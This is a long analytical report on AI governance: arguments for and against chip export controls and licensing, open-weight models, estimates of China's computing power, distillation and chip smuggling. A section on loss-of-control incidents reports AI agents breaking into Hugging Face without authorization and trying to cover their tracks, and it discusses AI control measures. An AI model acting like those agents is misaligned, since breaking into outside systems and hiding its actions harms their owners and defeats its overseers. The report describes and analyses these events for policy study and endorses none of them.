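Opponents of chip controls and training licenses have different reasons for their position. Some academics expect AI to change the world slowly, and would rather prepare society for it than hold back its development. Defenders of open-weight models worry more that a few companies or governments will control AI than that it will escape human control. Chipmakers and their allies in Washington want as much of the world as possible to use American technology.

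### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think that it could transform society, but over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. In their account, researchers first invent a method, companies then turn it into products, and organizations slowly rearrange their work around those products. A sudden advance in the laboratory does little to speed up the later stages.

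Electric power did not raise productivity much until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption in such areas gives regulators time to write rules for particular uses of AI.

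Slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can use a new model the day they get it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in a May 2026 article in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so they expect email filters and secure browsers to protect people better than restrictions on the model would. They also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them, yet they became a standard tool for defenders.

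Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience. For example, they would defend against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

AI could also supply some of the defenses. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that a system able to help design a deadly virus might also help design a vaccine, so a ban on superintelligence could block both. But it also calls for independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems, so someone can oppose a ban and still favor something close to licensing.

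### The objection to "nonproliferation"

Narayanan and Kapoor group chip controls, training licenses and bans on open-weight models as "nonproliferation", because all are meant to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They object mainly that nonproliferation makes safety depend on a few barriers. Someone could leak a model's weights, or find a much cheaper way to train one, and a society that had neglected its other defenses would be badly exposed. Restrictions also leave more people dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect all of its users, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

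They object to some measures more than others. In the May 2026 article they call chip export controls "a modest intervention" and accept that countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. But they say the controls do little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To stop the spread, a government would also have to restrict open models and control who could use the closed ones. They fear the government would then decide what AI research people may publish.

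Opponents of restricting AI chips and training cite encryption as an example. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI lacks a physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute on the opposite premise, that chips are scarce and countable. The two claims are partly compatible, because a shortage of chips limits who can train a frontier model but not who can copy a published one. Controls are therefore better at delaying the first dangerous model than at containing it afterward. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months' delay could help defenders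 prepare, so part of the dispute is about whether defenders would use the time.

A deeper disagreement concerns how to act on a risk that nobody can measure. Supporters of strict rules often multiply the probability of a disaster by its cost. Suppose a licensing system would cost $50 billion and prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. It is worth having if

probability of disaster > $50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5 percent.

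A forecaster who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01 percent should reject restrictions on chips and training, while one who puts it at 10 percent should welcome them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of AI risk vary this much, and that neither past cases nor a precise theory can settle which is right. They conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

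Supporters of licensing can answer that leaving companies alone is also a bet on an unknown probability. Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the bet by choosing policies that help whatever the probability is, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. This puts them much closer to supporters of disclosure laws than to opponents of all regulation. But they admit that one of their recommendations, encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

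Resilience is hard to put into practice because so many people have to do the work. Hospitals, schools and power companies would all need better security, while a licensing agency would deal with only a handful of developers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government's record on resilience is poor. They still want the government to improve, partly because the next dangerous technology will require the same abilities.

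### What the break-ins changed for Narayanan and Kapoor

The 2025 essay predicted that people would trust an AI system with important tasks only after it had proved reliable in minor ones. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had adopted them for any task. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

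They now want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in AI control, or security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it tries to misbehave. They distinguish this from alignment, the effort to make the agent behave well in the first place. They say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but that more capable agents will need better ones. They think standards for how AI companies organize themselves would be a key way to "pace the frontier", a phrase they take from Dario Amodei.

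They have not changed their view on the speed of change. They argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual trouble, since the agents were bad at covering their tracks and were discovered long before they could do serious harm. The argument has some merit, but people mostly learn about the agents that get caught, so the evidence would not include a more capable agent that hid its tracks.

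Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The 2025 essay also says to watch how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks. People who want a pause would object that signs of a discontinuity could come too late to act on, because if AI systems began improving themselves quickly, the government might have little time to create institutions it had earlier judged unnecessary.

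### The defense of open models

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, used this argument against licensing that summer in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). His paper responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung and colleagues suggested licenses for frontier models.

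Howard thinks licensing could be most dangerous in the very case its supporters worry about, in which AI turns out to be extremely powerful. A company that holds a model's weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run as many copies as its chips allow, while customers who reach it over a network get only what the company permits. If licensing leaves a few companies with the weights, their power over everyone else will grow as AI becomes more powerful. Governments would want that power too, and thieves would have a reason to steal the weights.

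Jeremy Howard also doubts that anyone can certify a general-purpose model as safe, since its owner can later adapt it to almost any purpose. He would regulate harmful uses instead and keep the models open, so many people can study them and build defenses. He describes a delicate balance between "defending society and empowering society to defend itself" in his abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduces in *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023).

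Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, shares Howard's fear of concentrated power. In 2023 he signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which rejected the idea that only tight private control of AI models could prevent large-scale harm. He also argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and in 2024 he compared regulating superintelligence to regulating transatlantic jet airliners in 1925. Howard's argument does not depend on this prediction and becomes more urgent if LeCun is wrong.

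Open models do not fully solve the problem of concentrated power. Only an organization with many chips can train a frontier model, and it can stop publishing the weights at any time. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, the public can also be safer when one careful owner controls a model than when a million people can use it. Howard's argument depends on the assumption that open access helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

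Researchers can partly test that assumption by measuring marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If an attacker using textbooks and search engines has a 2 percent chance of success, and an open model raises it to 3 percent, the marginal risk is one percentage point. A defender of open models should accept some limits if there is strong evidence that they greatly increase a catastrophic risk and there is no practical defense against it.

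The Hugging Face break-in did not provide that evidence. The agents ran on unreleased models inside a closed company, which fits Howard's view that secrecy does not guarantee safety. The head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, responded by calling for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. But OpenAI could at least stop its own agents, whereas nobody could have stopped every copy of an open model.

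Views have shifted more visibly at Meta, which became the best-known corporate supporter of open-weight models while LeCun worked there. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving AI and asked the industry to change course. His warning was about developing superintelligence, and a company could act on it without abandoning open weights.

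### The chip industry's case

Chip companies argue that every sale Washington blocks gives a foreign competitor a customer. That competitor can spend the money on better chips, while the American company has less to spend on research. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and must rework them to run on another maker's hardware. A Chinese company that has moved its programs to Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia, and its work makes Huawei's chips more useful to buyers elsewhere.

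In May 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure, saying his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. In Townhall, Todd Tiahrt, a Republican former congressman, urges Congress to leave the three chip bills out of the defense package. He argues that a country's choice of chips helps determine whose software and services it will use, and he partly blames Biden's controls for the rapid growth in Huawei's sales. He also quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, which calls the chip-security requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

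According to its accounts, Nvidia earned about $17 billion of its $130 billion in revenue from China in the year to January 2025, and spent about 10 percent of its revenue on research and development. If that share stayed the same, losing the whole Chinese market would reduce its research budget by about $1.7 billion a year. But its total revenue more than doubled that year, with the 2023 controls in force, because customers elsewhere were buying so many chips. The argument that export controls reduce research funding would be stronger if demand outside China weakened.

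The Trump administration accepts much, but not all, of the industry's case. It allowed H200 sales to China and promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software, but its rules still keep Blackwell chips from China and limit the renting of chips abroad. It opposes licensing at home on the grounds that the United States is in a race with China. Smaller developers also object that the largest companies could afford the lawyers needed for licensing and might come to influence the regulator.

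### The satellite precedent

Tiahrt and other opponents of the chip bills often cite the history of export controls on American satellites. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed at launch. Engineers from the American companies Hughes and Loral helped investigate, and members of Congress concluded that the engineers' advice could improve Chinese missiles. In the 1998 defense bill, which Tiahrt voted for, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's munitions list, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) along with missiles and fighter jets.

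A single controlled American part could bring a whole foreign satellite under these rules. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space therefore developed satellites it advertised as "ITAR-free", and China launched several of them. According to industry figures, the American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from roughly 63 percent before the change to about 42 percent afterward.

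In *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base and the Impact of Export Controls* (2008), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that the export controls had encouraged foreign competitors and burdened small American suppliers most. It drew on a government survey in which companies blamed the controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. The companies made these estimates themselves and had an interest in looser rules.

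The fall in market share is weaker evidence than it looks. The telecommunications crash cut demand for satellites soon after the rules changed, and a weak euro made European satellites cheaper. American companies had also just finished building two large satellite networks, Iridium and Globalstar, which had raised the American share in the late 1990s. The ITAR-free line ended in 2013, after Thales Alenia Space learned that some of its American parts were controlled after all. American companies probably lost business because of the rules, but nobody has shown that the rules caused most of the decline.

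In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. Congress allowed this in a law signed in January 2013, almost 15 years after imposing the restriction. Tiahrt uses this delay to argue against writing chip controls into law, and it is his best point, because BIS can revise its own rules much faster. But although Congress had decided that burdening sales to friendly countries was a mistake, the 2013 law kept the ban on satellite exports to China, the country it had originally been worried about.

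The satellite precedent therefore applies best to chip rules that burden buyers outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have burdened them almost everywhere, and the November 2026 rule burdens them in Singapore, Brazil and three other countries. Buyers there who fear losing access to American chips have a reason to look for another supplier, as satellite buyers did.

The satellite comparison applies less well to a ban on selling the best chips to China. European companies could already build good satellites in 1998, so customers could buy from them instead. A Chinese chipmaker has to compete without ASML's best machines. The MATCH Act would try to close off allied suppliers as well, which Congress never managed with satellites. Lost sales alone cannot show that a security control failed. The satellite rules were meant to keep rocket expertise from China, and they could have done that even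 while American manufacturers lost customers.

The industry's case would be weaker if buyers cut off from American chips mostly went without, or if customers in other countries kept choosing American chips despite the rules. It would be stronger if those customers began moving to Huawei in large numbers. Nvidia has a financial reason to interpret mixed evidence in its own favor, and the July break-in gave it no reason to reconsider, since the agents belonged to an American company. It has changed its tone under pressure from Congress. Eastland reports that Huang said at the Senate hearing on December 3 that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied against a bill to require much the same thing, and said the company had spent $5 million doing so.

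The 2026 incidents shifted the Trump administration's position slightly. Trump accepted outside checks that begin during training when he signed the September accord, but he still rejects mandatory licensing.

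## Do chip controls hold back rival countries' AI?

Chip controls make AI safer only if they leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, its models are weaker as a result, and that weakness reduces the danger. There is less evidence for each of these conditions than for the one before. China is clearly short of chips, but its best models trail American ones by months rather than years, and it is hard to show that the gap has made anyone more careful.

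### How much computing power China has

Nobody outside China has a full count of its AI chips, so researchers estimate the total from sales, customs records, company reports and guesses about smuggling. They usually give it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million.

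| Where the computing power comes from | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

A second writer for ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs, and also arrived at 2.8 million. He admits that his estimate involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

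*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. This is fairly close to ChinaTalk's total for China, which without the rented chips is about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the 20 million it gives for the whole world. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese data include only verified systems and should be read as a minimum.

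The difference is larger at the biggest sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

Opponents of the controls point to Huawei's growth, often citing a figure of 572,000 accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap* that the figure comes from the market research firm IDC. IDC counted about 2 million accelerators shipped in China in those six months, 28 percent from Huawei and 34 percent from Nvidia. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips these were, or whether it had counted smuggled ones.

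Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, but its accounts show that it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, Eastland reports. That revenue and IDC's count both contradict Jensen Huang, who has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is now zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

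Counting chips also overstates Huawei's position, because its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would then make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but with less than 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The gap in usable computing power may be even larger, since Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle.

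### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

Huawei's most immediate problem is a shortage of the fast memory that accelerators need. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign-made stacks of this memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 will use fast memory made in China, and half will use a slower kind.

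Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made fast memory alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028 would raise that to only 11 percent.

Huawei's processors are also limited by their manufacturer, SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's best machines. SMIC's leading process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips, and SMIC gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC plans to increase advanced production fivefold over two years. But even under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

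These limits come mostly from controls on memory and chipmaking machines rather than from the ban on selling finished chips. IFP, a think tank that favors both kinds of restriction, argues that Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale because of the controls on machines. A government could therefore allow more chip sales and still hold back Huawei, while a ban on chip sales could fail to do so if allied countries kept selling the machines.

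### What China would have had without the controls

The effect of the controls depends on how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and a few other restricted markets had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. If Chinese buyers took a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would get about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the total China can use now.

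Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, its 880,000 H100-equivalents would replace less than a fifth of the 4.6 million that China lost. This is evidence against the claim that the controls have backfired by building up Huawei. CFR, a foreign policy think tank that wants to keep the controls, similarly calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

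American controls are only partly responsible for the shortage, however. The Chinese government makes companies ask permission to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, because it wants them to buy Chinese ones. It might have done this without the American controls, although probably later and less strictly. So the controls have almost certainly reduced China's computing power, but by less than the 4.6 million figure suggests.

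### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI ability. It finds that every leading model on this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Government testers get similar results. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and judged its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

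Both Chinese models are open-weight. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how well such models can hack. It reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so the lag has shortened while the controls have been in force.

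Stanford University's 2026 AI Index goes further, saying that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, 2026). This can still fit the other results, because a small difference in score can take several months to make up.

The lag in months also depends on how someone measures it. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50 in June, and American models scored 48 in December and 53 in February. The lag is six months measured from the weaker American model and four months measured from the stronger one. It would be longer if testers could include unreleased models that American companies use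 internally.

None of these figures shows what caused the lag. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after them. Chinese companies might trail even without controls, since American companies started earlier and have more money.

### What Chinese developers say holds them back

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that computing power was the biggest constraint and that China's main disadvantage was in resources rather than know-how, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. In a transcript of the meeting that leaked in July, he says the chip shortage affects the quality of models, the number of experiments a company can run and its ability to keep its best researchers, according to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko*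 (2026).

In the transcript, Liang also says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. For a much larger model, he says, it would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript and that Liang did not explain the four-to-one comparison. He was also asking for money, so he had a reason to stress what it could buy. Still, a founder has little to gain from telling investors that his company lacks chips American law prevents it from buying.

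DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips supports him. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The chips have been more useful for running finished models. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to them before releasing it in April, and Alibaba and Tencent offered the model to customers within hours of the release.

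Liang is more hopeful about the future. He told the investors that American restrictions had sped up work on Chinese alternatives and that a breakthrough could come fairly soon. The delivery company Meituan already claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines both Liang's claims and Meituan's. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can train large models, though not necessarily as cheaply or as often as Nvidia's.

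### How better methods close the gap

China's lag is short for a country with a seventh of America's computing power. One reason is that training methods keep improving, so a developer can reach the same result each year with fewer operations. The earlier formula for a lead in time works here too, except that *g* now measures how many times more efficient training becomes each year. A rival with *k* times less computing power reaches the leader's present level after

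catch-up time in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*.

For *k* = 8, this is 1.9 years if *g* is 3 and 1.2 years if *g* is 6.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of *g*. It compared more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. The halving time could plausibly have been from five to 14 months. An eightfold disadvantage takes three halvings to overcome, so the rival would need two years on the central estimate, 15 months on the fast one and three and a half years on the slow one.

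More recent estimates are mostly higher. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei guessed that *g* was about 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, found faster progress than his earlier paper, again with wide uncertainty. Nobody has a precise figure for the methods in use today, partly because the leading companies keep many of them secret.

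The formula also assumes that a new method helps a developer with few chips as much as one with many. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, casts doubt on this. They retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade and could explain only a small part of the improvement that Ho and Besiroglu had measured. Most of the rest came from a change in network design that helps large training runs far more than small ones. A country short of chips would therefore benefit less from new methods than the formula implies.

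However, the formula holds the rival's computing power fixed. If that power also quadruples every year, the time to close an eightfold gap falls to ln 8 ÷ ln (3 × 4), or about ten months. This is within the range Epoch AI has measured, although the match means little because two of the three numbers are guesses. After those ten months, the rival has reached the level the leader had at the start, but the leader is ten months further on, so better methods limit how long the lag can get without removing it.

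A country that uses scarce chips to catch up in training is also left short of chips to run its models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and weaker demand explain some of this gap, but a shortage of chips also limits how much AI companies can sell.

### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The stronger model learned to solve these problems through expensive trial and error, much of which the developer can skip.

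DeepSeek measured the benefit in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), using a model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47 percent of a set of competition math problems when trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 73 percent when trained instead on examples produced with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

Export controls on hardware don't prevent a company from distilling an American model, which means training its own model on the American one's outputs and so benefiting from computation done on American chips. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improving its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and says Moonshot had access to GB300 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* reports both allegations. If they are true,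 Kimi K3 is poor evidence that China can match American models with the chips it is allowed to have.

The Decoder finds some support for the distillation charge in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks, but on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser it scored 32 percent, against 76 percent for the leading American models. It never gained full control, while the American models did on 20 of the 41. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying its models would get few examples of that skill. The results fit distillation, but they would also fit a company that had put less effort into training its model to hack.

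Distillation can shorten a developer's lag, but it is a poor way to take the lead because the developer has to wait for a better model to copy. American companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and watching for unusual patterns of questions. Chip controls do not help with either task.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

The clearest benefit of the gap is that it gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar ability. The danger is real, since Kimi K3 completed AISI's whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from helping. But four to seven months is short for a hospital or a water company that takes years to replace old software. The gap would also close at once if an American company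 released the weights of its best model.

It is harder to tell whether a lead makes developers more careful, as Amodei hoped. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. It was well ahead of every competitor, so a company can use a lead to be more careful. But that lead did not come from chip controls, which began in October 2022, and OpenAI was ahead of American companies as well as Chinese ones. Nobody has shown that an American company has since spent longer on safety because China was behind. In September 2026, Amodei called for the companies to coordinate on pacing themselves, which suggests that they worry at least as much about one another as about China.

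Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out the theory in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, developers race to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses how much care to take. More care makes a disaster less likely but slows the developer down. If two developers know each other's abilities, the most care the leader can take without tempting the other to overtake it is

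chance that the leader's system is safe = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the amount of care the leader could take and still tie with a rival that took none. Enmity runs from 0, when a developer does not mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 give a 40 percent chance of a safe system. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 60 percent. But if they also raise enmity to 0.75, the chance is again 40 percent. Supporters of the controls are counting on the larger lead, while critics fear the added enmity. The model doesn't show which effect is larger. It also treats each country as a single developer, which leaves out the race among American companies.

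The controls seem to have made China more determined. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang speaks in the leaked minutes of a "historic mission" and says that DeepSeek buys Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. But Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips in 2015, when it published its Made in China 2025 plan, so the controls did not start this effort. IFP says China would probably protect Huawei's home market even if Nvidia could sell there freely.

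ChinaTalk also noted that the dangers of very powerful AI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors. This was only one meeting, and it was about money, but it does suggest that being behind has not made DeepSeek more cautious. A company trying to catch up also has less time for safety work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the change in who can get which chips contributed to the recent boom in efficient open models. If so, the controls may have weakened Chinese models but also encouraged open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

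### What would settle the question

Nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed if the country had been free to buy every chip it wanted. The H200 sales that Washington allowed in January 2026 might have given some indication, but Beijing restricted the purchases and Nvidia then stopped selling, so researchers will have to learn from smaller changes.

Starting February 17, 2027, data centers abroad will need a license to keep renting large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. Some of those companies depend heavily on rented chips, while others mostly use their own. If the companies that depend on rented chips fall behind the others over the following year, that would be the best evidence so far that access to chips determines how good a Chinese model is. The comparison will provide weaker evidence if many of the data centers get licenses.

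Huawei's output in 2027 will test the supply forecasts. Epoch AI expects that output to depend on what Chinese suppliers can make and smugglers can bring in once the foreign memory is gone. If output still grows quickly, the controls on memory and machines are weaker than they appear.

The gap in computing power should also widen over the next two years, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. If chips are holding China back, its models should fall further behind American ones. If the lag stays at around seven months, better methods and distillation probably matter more than supporters of the controls believe. To keep distilled models from looking stronger than they are, testers would need to use private questions and include skills that American companies do not let their customers see.

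Evidence about caution would have to come from inside the companies. Board minutes or an auditor's report might show that a company delayed a model because it thought it had time to, or released one early because it thought a Chinese rival was close.

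## Can controlled chips be kept from prohibited users?

ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips make up about a quarter of China's computing power, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates about a third. Both figures exclude rented chips and rely on a few criminal cases, some investigative reporting and a good deal of guesswork.

### How researchers count smuggled chips

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of restricted chips, or at most a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year (CNAS, 2023). Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated the number for 2024 at about 140,000, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

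The CNAS researchers modeled small orders placed through shell companies and larger orders placed through cloud companies acting as fronts. They took the number of fronts and the size of orders from news reports where they could, guessed the rest, and ran the calculation many times with different values. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that these claims are probably unreliable.

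Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and combined the results. First, it added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and news stories, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

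Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators find:

smuggled chips = detected chips ÷ detection rate.

If 130,000 of the detected chips reached China, the total there would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent, and 1.3 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considers all three rates possible and uses 25 percent as its middle value, partly because that is a typical detection rate for tax evasion.

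The three estimates are closer together than this uncertainty suggests, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for its black-market estimate, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but customs agencies often report different figures for goods that pass through a third place such as Hong Kong, and not every server contains AI chips.

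### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's tally, and both were still allegations in early December 2026.

In March, federal prosecutors charged a founder of the California server maker Super Micro and two other people with smuggling servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to Mint. The indictment does not name the company, which said it was cooperating. In total, $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers reaching China, although it also says the intermediary sent most of its orders there.

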